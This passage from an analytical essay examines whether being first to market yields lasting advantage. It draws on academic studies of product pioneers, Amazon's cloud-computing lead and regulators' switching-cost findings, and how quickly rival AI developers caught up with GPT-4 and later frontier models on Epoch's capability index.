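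They thought the rest probably came from companies' own accounts of their history. One person in each business told PIMS whether it had been "one of the pioneers", and 52 percent said yes, including several competitors in the same category. That person may have joined decades after the product came out, and people at a successful company have good reason to remember it as the first.

Light beer shows both problems. The first brand that Golder and Tellis could find was Trommer's Red Letter, which went on sale in Brooklyn in 1961. It disappeared, and Miller Lite, which arrived in 1975, became the market leader. An influential 1986 study that used a different database recorded Miller Lite as the first entrant. The literature therefore treated light beer's pioneer as a surviving market leader, when the real pioneer had a share of zero. Personal computers have a similar history. Apple often gets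 credit as the pioneer, but MITS was selling a personal computer in 1975, and Apple entered along with dozens of other companies.

Crisco is the clearest case of a pioneer that lasted. It went on sale in 1911 as the first vegetable shortening, a solid cooking fat, and led the category when Golder and Tellis did their research some 80 years later. Even Crisco may not have led the whole time, since *Advertising Age* ranked it second in 1983.

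Golder and Tellis thought it was less clear that the other three leading pioneers owed their position to being first. Coca-Cola started as one of thousands of patent medicines, and its original ingredients included cocaine, which probably encouraged repeat purchases as much as any advantage from being early. RCA still had the largest share in colour television, but its owner, General Electric, had sold the business because it didn't make enough money. Bell dominated the telephone market only after it settled a patent dispute by agreeing to pay Western Union 20 percent of its revenues for 17 years.

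The results depend on how product categories are defined. Golder and Tellis treat 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox, which entered nine years later, as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the pioneer in plain-paper copying, which they regard as a separate market. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection. They argue that if categories are narrow enough, every successful company is the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against pioneer advantage. Both arguments have merit, but reclassifying Xerox as the pioneer would change little by itself. The number of pioneers still leading their categories would rise from four to five of the 36, or from 11 to 14 percent.

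### How often do followers fail?

A more serious objection is that a 47 percent failure rate means little unless we know how often followers fail. Perhaps most companies that enter a new market eventually fail, whether they enter early or late.

The early leaders' 8 percent can't settle this, because Golder and Tellis chose those firms for having already won. Followers that entered and left the market without ever leading it are missing, which is another form of survivorship bias. Popular accounts often overlook this. *Why Pioneers Have Arrows In Their Backs* (Blank, 2010), for example, presents the early leaders as "fast followers" and their success as a reason for start-ups not to go first. But 13 years is hardly fast, and a company that decides to follow can't also decide to become an early leader.

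In *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?*, Robinson and Min (2002) compared 167 market pioneers with 267 early followers. Each pioneer was the sole first entrant in a new market for industrial goods that began between the 1960s and the 1980s. Robinson and Min identified these markets using the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, an annual buying guide. The early followers were the firms that entered in the first year the pioneer had any competitors, typically about three years after the pioneer.

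After five years, 87 percent of the pioneers were still in the market, compared with 70 percent of the early followers. After ten years, the figures were 66 and 48 percent. The pioneers' advantage remained after Robinson and Min controlled for other differences, such as firm size and industry growth. Within ten years, 52 percent of the early followers had left the market, a higher failure rate than the 47 percent Golder and Tellis found for pioneers over much longer periods. The two sets of markets are too different to compare directly, but the 47 percent figure is not in itself an argument for waiting, because early followers often fail too.

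Part of the pioneers' advantage was that they had no competitors at first. When Robinson and Min measured survival from the year the first follower arrived, the five-year gap in survival shrank from 17 to 11 percentage points and the ten-year gap from 18 to 7. A longer lead also made a pioneer more likely to survive, but most of the benefit seems to have come during the monopoly. Once a follower had entered, the length of the lead no longer had a statistically significant effect. Followers did best if they waited about two years, which gave them time to learn from the pioneer before it became entrenched.

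The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Robinson and Min found that 66 percent of pioneers survived for ten years, while Golder and Tellis found that 53 percent survived up to the time of their research, which was often much longer, so their rate should be lower. Robinson and Min also left out consumer goods and most businesses that sold only locally, so their data would not have included a small Brooklyn beer. Their method missed markets that failed early, so a firm that tried to create a market and failed completely is unlikely to appear in their study. They suspected that pioneers run the greatest risk in such markets.

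A pioneer's advantage also depends on the kind of innovation. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral thesis that Robinson supervised at Purdue University, separated really new products from improvements on familiar ones. Among the improved products, the 184 pioneers survived significantly more often than the 298 early followers, but among the really new ones, the 55 pioneers did no better than the 101 early followers. Going first seems to lose its survival advantage when nobody yet knows what buyers want or whether the technology will work.

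The evidence on profits is thinner. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) cites a review in which 54 of 66 tests supported a first-mover advantage. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that the same review found studies much more likely to detect an advantage if they measured market share. The advantage disappeared when those studies, and studies with some other questionable methods, were excluded. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of profits, which found that pioneers made more money than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that, because their long-run costs were higher.

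### When technology changes quickly

Golder and Tellis found that 67 percent of pioneers failed in durable goods, such as video recorders and dishwashers, compared with 28 percent in goods that people use up, such as chewing gum and detergent. They attributed the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. The exact percentages don't mean much with only 18 categories of each type, but the explanation fits an argument that the business researchers Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla made in *Harvard Business Review* in 2005.

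Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005) gives a shorter version of their argument that a pioneer's prospects depend on how fast the technology and the market change. Pioneers do best when both change slowly. Hoover began selling its upright vacuum cleaner in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5 percent of households had bought one. The technology also changed little, so Hoover had time to win each new group of customers, and rivals found it hard to offer anything different.

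When the market grows quickly but the technology is stable, a pioneer can do well if it has the money and marketing to keep up with demand. When the technology changes quickly but customers are slow to buy, the pioneer faces years of losses while newcomers keep arriving with better products. Pioneers are most vulnerable when both change quickly. Netscape, for example, brought the first commercial web browser to market and then lost to Microsoft.

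Some of the article's examples are weaker than its argument. It presents Gillette's safety razor and Sony's Walkman as successful first movers, but Golder and Tellis classify both as followers. Panasonic had sold a personal stereo nine years before the Walkman, and the Star safety razor came out 27 years before Gillette's. The Walkman is still good evidence that a company with strong design and marketing can dominate a fast-growing market, but it isn't evidence that the company has to enter that market first.

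In *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) linked the pace of change to the mechanisms that protect a pioneer. Fast market growth, for instance, weakens the protection that switching costs provide, because locked-in customers make up a smaller share of the market. A follower can then build a business from new customers without taking any from the pioneer.

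Gomez and his co-authors tested these ideas on 65 mobile phone companies in 19 European markets between 1998 and 2008, when the industry was growing quickly and moving from second-generation to third-generation networks. The change in technology reduced the first movers' advantage in market share and profits, and fast growth also reduced their market share. This is better evidence than a collection of famous examples because the researchers knew exactly who had entered first in each country and could follow the companies over time, though it covers only one industry during one major change.

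The AI market is more like the browser market than the vacuum cleaner market. Developers release better models every few months, and the number of customers has grown quickly, so Suarez and Lanzolla's argument implies that an early leader should find it hard to stay ahead. One reason to be cautious about the comparison is that Suarez and Lanzolla assume no single company controls the pace of change, while the leading AI developers set much of it themselves. A company that replaces its own model with a better one is in a stronger position than a phone company whose equipment has become outdated.

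Fast change also doesn't have to be disruptive. Computer processors improved through many small steps, and a company that was good at making one generation had a head start on the next. Experience and money should help the leader in AI in the same way if progress comes mainly from using more computing power, but should help less if it comes from new methods that others can copy. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) studied high-technology industries with several generations of product and found that early entry helped only pioneers with strong technical skills. Pioneers with weak skills survived less often than firms that waited or stayed out of the new generation. Frontier AI developers presumably have strong technical skills, so the average pioneer may be a poor guide to how they will do.

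*First in, First out?* (2004) found that network effects made pioneers in office products and consumer durables less likely to survive on average, but helped them survive when the product was radically new or technologically intense. AI is technologically intense, but that does not mean its network effects are strong.

### What carries over to AI

The history of these markets is a good reason to doubt that the first company to sell an AI product will dominate the market just because it was first. An early start did not guarantee dominance for ChatGPT, a pioneer among chatbots, or for Amazon, a pioneer in cloud computing.

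However, the same history partly supports the view that there is a large prize to be won. More than half of the early leaders still led their categories at the time of Golder and Tellis's research, and most of the leaders of 1923 were still on top 60 years later. Market leadership can last for decades, but it seldom belongs to the company that sold the product first. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it. If AI works the same way, companies might stop trying to be first and instead race to be the biggest when the market takes off, which could leave just as little time for safety testing.

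Product markets also differ from races to make a discovery. A sufficiently capable AI system might speed up the research that leads to its successor. No product in the 36 categories had a comparable effect, so the pioneers' poor record there can't rule out a lasting lead of that kind. The telephone is the closest example in the sample to a research race. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had working models in 1876, and control of the patents was worth a fifth of Bell's revenues for 17 years.

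Golder and Tellis later extended their research to 66 markets. In a MarketingProfs article drawn from their book, they report that trying to be first often led companies to launch incomplete or flawed products, though the article includes no figures on how often this happened. A company that launches a flawed product mostly hurts itself, whereas the disasters in the racing models also ruin its rivals.

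As Alder's case showed, survival rates can't measure what a month's head start is worth. Fast technical change makes that value harder to judge, because it can shorten a lead while making each month of it matter more. Suppose a product has constant monthly sales until a better one replaces it on a fixed date. If it launches a month late, it loses 1.4 percent of its total sales if it would have sold for six years, and 17 percent if it would have sold for six months.

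In most of the markets that Golder and Tellis studied, a month's delay would probably have cost the pioneer only a month of sales. The eventual leader usually entered years later, so the order of entry would have stayed the same. AI companies are often separated by much less time. Robinson and Min did find 67 markets in which several firms entered in the first year, 358 firms in all, but they had to leave these out of the main comparison because the register was published only once a year and didn't show which firm had entered first.

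## Amazon's lead in cloud computing

Amazon entered cloud computing in March 2006, when its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS) began renting out storage over the internet. In August it began renting out computers by the hour. Start-ups that once had to buy servers before they had any customers could now pay only for the computing they used.

Smaller hosting companies soon sold similar services, but the big technology firms were slow to follow. Google launched a service for running customers' applications in 2008, and Microsoft opened its cloud, Azure, to paying customers in 2010. Neither offered a finished equivalent of Amazon's rented computers until 2013. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, later said that AWS had been lucky to go seven years without like-minded competition.

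The market was tiny for much of that time. Three years after its commercial launch, according to Amazon (2026), AWS had a run rate (recent revenue scaled to a full year) of $58 million. It now takes in that much in under three hours. A month's delay at that stage would have cost AWS about $5 million in sales but would hardly have affected its lead, because Google and Microsoft were still years from matching its main product.

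### What counts as the cloud

How much of the market Amazon has kept depends on what one counts. The most widely quoted estimates, from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, cover raw computing, storage and networking (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), tools for building and running applications on top of these (platform as a service, or PaaS), and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. They exclude finished software such as email.

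On this definition, Amazon was still gaining market share in the third quarter of 2017, eleven years after launching its cloud service, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40%; Amazon Still Increases its Share*. By 2021 it had just over 32 percent of the market, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025), and its share has slipped since. The table combines market shares from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, and from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), with the companies' revenues from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

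| | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q4 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 28% | 26% | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 21% | 19% | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google | 13% | 14% | 16% | $30.7 billion | 103% |

The market grew by 55 percent in that year, to $168 billion a quarter, so even Microsoft, which grew by nearly half, lost share. The three points of share that Amazon lost are worth about $5 billion a quarter, but its quarterly revenue rose by $13 billion over the same period.

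Small movements in these shares may come from how revenue is counted. A footnote to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* explains that Synergy changed its treatment of Microsoft in 2024, which makes older figures hard to compare with newer ones. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives the three leaders a combined 67 percent for the second quarter of 2026, but the third-quarter shares add up to 61 percent. Customers can't have moved that fast, so Synergy probably changed what it counts. Google's revenue also includes non-cloud sales of its own AI chips to other data centre operators.

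Whether Amazon is in first place depends on how the market is defined. *Summary of final decision* (2025), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, measures infrastructure services (IaaS) and platform services (PaaS) separately, for the UK and the European Economic Area together. It gives Amazon and Microsoft 30 to 40 percent of IaaS each in 2024. In PaaS, Microsoft led with 20 to 30 percent, and Amazon had 10 to 20 percent. Amazon's twenty years in first place are based on the worldwide market for both kinds of service combined, and it's less clear that Amazon still leads in Europe.

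### Why customers stay

The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch cloud provider in a year. At 1 percent a year, a provider would still have 90 percent of its customers after a decade, not counting those that went out of business.

Leaving a provider is difficult. Providers charge customers egress fees for moving data out of their data centres, and these fees weigh most heavily on small customers and those that store a lot of data. Each provider's services also have their own features and interfaces, so a company that built its systems on Amazon's database tools has to rebuild parts of those systems to run on Microsoft's. Much of what its engineers know about Amazon's tools is also no use elsewhere.

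Multihoming, or using more than one cloud provider, does little to weaken Amazon's hold on its customers. Some large customers split their work between providers but still spend most of their money with one, and few small and medium-sized customers split their work at all. Moving data between clouds costs money and adds delays.

A low switching rate could mean that customers are satisfied rather than trapped. Customers told the CMA that the providers offer quality and innovation, but many also said that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweigh the benefits. The CMA concluded that the barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had also warned in its *Cloud services market study final report* that discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount encourage them to put everything in one cloud. The CMA was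 less worried about these discounts than about the switching barriers, because it decided that rivals could profitably compete against them.

Size protects Amazon as well. A new provider has to build and equip data centres before it can sell anything, and it loses most of that money if it fails. Larger providers have lower average costs and attract customers with a wider range of services. However, any provider that gets big enough has these advantages, and Microsoft gained them without being first. The only advantages that clearly come from Amazon's early start are the customers who signed up early and the engineers who learned its tools because there was little else to learn.

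Regulators have begun to make it cheaper to leave a cloud provider. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft had agreed by March 2026 to let UK customers who switch move their data out free of charge over at least 180 days, even if they are moving only one service. They had also agreed to charge customers who use two clouds side by side no more than the cost of the transfer. In the EU, the Data Act ends switching charges in January 2027. By October 2026 the European Commission was also preparing to put both companies' clouds under its Digital Markets Act, a set of rules for the largest technology platforms, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026).

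Lower fees may not change much, because customers would still have to rebuild and retrain. The CMA said in March that it had yet to see whether the measures gave customers more choice in practice. In October it said that the fees had come down but that AWS and Microsoft still had more to do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*).

### How Amazon lost share while keeping its customers

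A market leader that keeps nearly all its customers can still lose share if the market grows faster than it does. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. At that rate, nearly two thirds of the 2024 total had been added since 2020. That gave Amazon's rivals plenty of new business to compete for, as Suarez and Lanzolla predict for fast-growing markets.

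Microsoft was especially well placed to win new spending because it had been selling to the same companies for decades. More than a million UK businesses and public bodies use its business software, according to CMA figures from October 2026. Many of them run Windows Server or Microsoft's SQL Server database, and they need these programs in the cloud too. The CMA found that the price Microsoft charges Amazon and Google for some of this software can be higher than what some of its own cloud customers pay. Customers with existing licences for certain products usually can't use them on a rival's cloud. Customers use some of these programs far more on Azure than on the other two clouds, and the CMA concluded that the licensing terms explain at least part of the difference.

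Switching costs worked against Amazon in this case. Companies found it hard to give up Microsoft's software, which helped Microsoft sell them a cloud service it had launched years after Amazon's. A first mover in one market may have little protection from a company that customers already depend on in a related market.

More recently, demand for AI has brought new kinds of rivals into the market. The CMA judged in July 2025 that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud, though it expected AI to matter more over time. Judging by Synergy's worldwide figures, that change seems to have begun since. AI services now make up about a third of the market, and they were the main reason Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year. Neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips, are growing even faster from a small base. CoreWeave, the largest, grew from almost no revenue to more than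 $1.5 billion a quarter in two years. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, started selling cloud services in 2026 and already has about 3 percent of the market.

Amazon's existing customers did little to protect it from these newcomers. The CMA found that AI computing and ordinary cloud computing are not substitutes, and that most buyers of AI computing were AI developers. These buyers wanted very large numbers of chips, and Amazon had to compete for them much as it would in a new market. It had some success, and its AI services had a run rate of more than $15 billion by early 2026. Some of the newcomers may not last. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of them to find it very hard to make a profit.

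### The rewards of coming second

Cloud computing is one of the best recent business examples of a lasting first-mover advantage. Amazon started first and is still the largest provider worldwide two decades later. Lieberman and Montgomery's rule of thumb was to ask for a mechanism behind such an advantage, and the CMA has documented one in detail. Amazon's position is also very profitable. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 39 percent of its sales.

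But its main rivals did well too. The CMA found that both Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, as one expects of companies with market power. According to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), Google, in third place, made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the same quarter, three times as much as a year earlier. This was 36 percent of its sales, a margin now almost as high as Amazon's.

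These profits give a rough idea of what the race was worth. Suppose a late entrant keeps Google's $11.1 billion (B) and the prize is Amazon's extra $6.7 billion (Π). If hurrying brought a 2 percent chance of disaster, the two-firm threshold from earlier would be 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 when the prize equals what the loser keeps. That is a fairly large improvement in a company's chance of finishing first. The real prize was larger, because one quarter leaves out the years when Amazon was making money and Google Cloud was losing it. But some of Amazon's extra profit must come from running the business well, not from starting early.

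Microsoft and Google are also unusual among the companies that Amazon beat to the market. Both could afford to spend heavily for years, and Google Cloud didn't make a quarterly profit until 2023. Most other late entrants ended up much smaller, with Oracle at 4 percent of the market and IBM at about 1 percent. The large rewards went to three companies, so a company had good reason to make sure it was one of them. But it had several years to do that, and having a great deal of money mattered more than starting early.

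Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company has to invest to keep its lead. Amazon expects to invest about $220 billion in 2026, mostly in AWS, and its free cash flow over the twelve months to September was negative $42.4 billion.

### Moving data and changing models

AI developers hope for the kind of loyalty that Amazon's cloud customers show, but a model is much easier to replace than a cloud provider. A company's software usually just sends text to a model over the internet and gets an answer back. The table compares what a typical business customer has to do to replace each.

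| | To change cloud provider | To change AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Copy all of it to the new provider | Usually nothing, since the data stays where it was |
| Software | Rebuild the parts that depend on the old provider's services | Point requests at the new model and adjust the instructions |
| Staff | Learn a new set of tools | Learn the new model's habits |
| Testing | Check that every system still works | Check that the answers are still good enough |
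| Using two at once | Pay to move data between them and manage both | Send each request to whichever model suits it |

Amazon makes money from this difference. Its Bedrock service offers models from several developers, and Fortune (2023) noted that Amazon gave customers more freedom to switch between models than Microsoft did. By late 2026, Bedrock carried both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A customer can replace one with the other without changing its data, security settings or contract with Amazon.

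Jassy expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality to coexist within two or three years, with most companies using several, sometimes within a single application. His forecast appears in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October earnings call. Jassy has an obvious interest in this outcome, because a platform that offers every model is worth more when no single model is much better than the rest.

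Changing models does take some work. A hospital that has spent months checking one model's summaries of patient records would have to check the new model's just as carefully. A company may also have trained a version of a model on its own examples, and it can't take that version to another developer. The evidence on ChatGPT and its rivals bears on how often customers actually switch. Even where switching is easy, becoming a supplier is hard, because training a frontier model, like building data centres, takes a great deal of capital.

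A cloud provider that signs up a customer a month before its rival is ready may therefore keep that customer for decades, while an AI developer with the same head start may gain little more than a month's extra profit, as in a perpetual race. If any company keeps the customer long term, it may be the cloud provider that stores the customer's data, even if the customer came for what the AI developer built.

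Cloud services and AI models may become more alike in how hard they are to replace. An AI system that keeps a record of a company's past work, has access to its internal systems and runs tasks for weeks at a time would be much harder to replace than one that only answers requests. Meanwhile, the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of moving between clouds, at least somewhat.

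## GPT-4 and the companies that caught up

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for about a year no other company had a model as capable. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress. GPT-4 is therefore a good test of whether reaching the frontier first tends to produce a lasting lead.

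GPT-4's lead ended on 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. By then GPT-4 had been out for 352 days, not counting the time when only OpenAI's staff had it.

### How Epoch scores a model

Whether one model overtook another depends on how one measures capability. Epoch uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. No single benchmark could compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026, because tests that were hard for GPT-4 are trivial for the newer model, and GPT-4 would have scored near zero on tests that are hard in 2026.

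Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 would score 12 percent, one at 140 would score 50 percent, one at 150 would score 88 percent and one at 160 would score 98 percent. Models above 160 would have scores too close together for the benchmark to be much use in comparing them.

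Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with the models' capabilities, using models that have taken several of the same tests. GPT-4 and a 2026 model may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared because models released in between took both the old tests and the new ones. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR.

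The method has known weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest. Developers may report only flattering results, so Epoch also runs its own tests. Because Epoch estimates everything together, a new benchmark result can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested.

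The error bars are wide, especially for older models. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90 percent interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5, with an interval from 122.1 to 128.9. The 0.3-point difference is too small to show which model was better. If Claude 3 Opus was slightly worse than GPT-4, the first rival to pass OpenAI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI's lead lasted 15 months.

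GPT-4's lead probably wasn't much shorter than a year. Epoch scores OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 more than four points below the original, which may be noise or a real decline. Claude 3 Opus was the first rival model to beat even that lower score.

### Counting the companies that reached GPT-4's level

In September 2023, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described a market in which no other model matched GPT-4. In the October 2024 version of their paper *Concentrating Intelligence*, they counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. In the November version, they counted 16.

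They took these counts from the LMSYS leaderboard, on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings with a formula from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

By 4 November 2024, the leading companies' models were rated much closer to one another than to the original GPT-4, which had led a year before. The top model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a rating of 1340, and the original GPT-4 had 1186, which means voters would prefer the newer model about 71 percent of the time. Anthropic, the fourth-placed company, was 54 points behind OpenAI, so voters would prefer OpenAI's model to Anthropic's 58 percent of the time.

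Votes measure which answers people like, an easier standard to meet than solving a set of hard problems. On Epoch's index, only six developers had matched the original GPT-4 by the same date: OpenAI itself, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Part of the difference is coverage, because Epoch scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. For example, xAI was third on the leaderboard that November but doesn't enter Epoch's table until a version of its model dated December. But a gap of ten developers is too big for missing data alone to explain, so the claim that "16 companies caught up with GPT-4" needs the qualification that users judged the models.

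By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models whose developers probably used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train them. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25, about twice that threshold, although the threshold is often called GPT-4 scale. Only 16 of the 33 models, including GPT-4, have estimates at least as high as GPT-4's. Another eight have no numerical estimate, and Epoch included them because of how well they performed or how much hardware their developers owned. Epoch's method of inferring training computation from benchmark scores was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models with known figures.

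The 33 models come from 12 developers, including the oil company Aramco. The list shows how many organisations could pay for a training run of that size, but not how many could build a frontier model. Aramco's model doesn't appear in Epoch's capability table, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had no models on the list, both passed GPT-4's score in 2024.

In Epoch's capability table of September 2026, 14 developers, including OpenAI, had a model that scored at least as high as the original GPT-4. They were the six from 2024 plus Microsoft, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Nvidia and Thinking Machines.

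The same table shows that rivals caught up with GPT-5 faster than with GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Google matched its score after 103 days, and nine rivals had done so within a year. Nine rivals took 28 months to match GPT-4. The comparison somewhat overstates how much faster rivals became, because GPT-4 was a much bigger jump. GPT-5 beat the previous best model by 2.5 points, whereas no rival in Epoch's table came within five points of GPT-4 during 2023.

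### Seventeen changes at the top

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on the index has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run, and that the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. A recount from Epoch's September table also gives 17 changes, counting Claude 3 Opus as the first, and a median stay of 48 days.

Those figures understate how long companies held the lead, because they count each model separately. Eight of the 17 changes happened when OpenAI replaced one of its own models with a better one. In the other nine, the lead passed from one company to another. Adding up the days each company led between 14 March 2023 and 1 September 2026 gives a different result.

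| | Record-setting models | Days at the top | Share of the time | Longest unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 1,020 | 81% | 352 days |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 16% | 84 days |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 3% | 23 days |

No other company appears among the leaders. OpenAI's share of the time in the lead falls to 73 percent if the count starts after GPT-4's roughly year-long lead. Over the full period up to early October 2026, its share is still about four-fifths, whichever company led in September. Leaving out OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions doesn't change any of the dates when the lead passed from one company to another.

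Small differences in score matter more. In Epoch AI's September table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by 0.8 points, but an earlier edition from the same summer had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. On the earlier scores, OpenAI would have kept the lead all summer, and its share would be 87 percent. The intervals of the old and new leaders overlap in 15 of the 17 changes. The two exceptions came in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1, its first reasoning models. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models were equally good, but many of those 15 changes could have happened weeks earlier or later, or not at all.

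OpenAI's 81 percent is consistent with a first-mover advantage, but also with other explanations. Korinek and Vipra describe OpenAI as the leader in language models since GPT-1 in 2018, so the skill, staff and money that produced GPT-4 were still available for its successors. Lieberman and Montgomery raised the same problem about Samsung's memory chips. OpenAI's lead in 2023 did not put it beyond reach, since rivals had overtaken it four times by the end of 2025.

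Each time OpenAI lost the top spot, it retook it quickly, after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days. Korinek and Vipra noticed that on the user-voted leaderboard, OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival had displaced it, in one case within a week, and they suspected this was no coincidence. Nobody trains a frontier model in 16 days, so OpenAI must have had these models nearly ready. A company can still move the release date at such short notice, which changes the time left for testing. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI cut any tests or had already finished them.

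A month's delay also matters more when leads are short. If Google had released each of its two record-setting models 30 days later, and everyone else had kept to their dates, neither would have led the index for even a day, because OpenAI's next model would already have been out. The same delay would have cut a typical record-setter's time in front by about 60 percent, but GPT-4's by less than a tenth. So the pressure to avoid delays has grown as leads have become shorter, at least for companies that care about being on top. How much they should care depends on whether customers follow the index, and ChatGPT's history suggests that many don't.

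The lead kept changing in the autumn of 2026. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a competing index from the firm Artificial Analysis, though Zvi complained in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use it yet. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 moved ahead of it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that it matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index, so who was leading depended on the index.

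### Why many reach last year's frontier and few reach today's

By Epoch AI's scores, fourteen developers have matched GPT-4 and ten have matched GPT-5. On 1 September 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored above 158. The next table lists each developer's best model and how long it came out after the first model to score at least as high. It leaves out Microsoft, whose latest model in the data is from 2024.

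| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 7 |
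| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 9 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 10 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 14 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 16 |

Many of these companies are only about half a year behind. But since the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, more than twice as fast as the best score among models without that technique. At that rate, a developer that needs six months to reach today's best score will still be about seven points behind the leaders when it gets there.

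Matching an older leading model costs less over time because training methods improve. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its December 2025 model, V3.2, with about a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-4, and V3.2 scores 20 points higher. Followers can also copy the methods that worked, and some save money by training on the outputs of the leader's models.

Reaching the current frontier keeps getting more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that spending on computing power for frontier systems has roughly tripled every year. At that rate, a frontier training run would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026 and about $350 billion in 2030. They say that if the trend simply continued, models could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, though they expect growth to slow before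 AI takes up a large part of the economy. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

The sums that developers raise have grown to match. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in its October 2024 funding round. Two years later, Zvi reported a single $63 billion debt deal for Anthropic to pay for Google's AI chips. A company that can't raise or borrow that much has little chance of staying at the frontier, however good its researchers are.

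A lack of chips or researchers can also hold back a company that has enough money. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips and had never been money. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts US computing power at around ten times China's. Researchers are scarce too. They prefer to work where the computing power is, Korinek and Vipra point out, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

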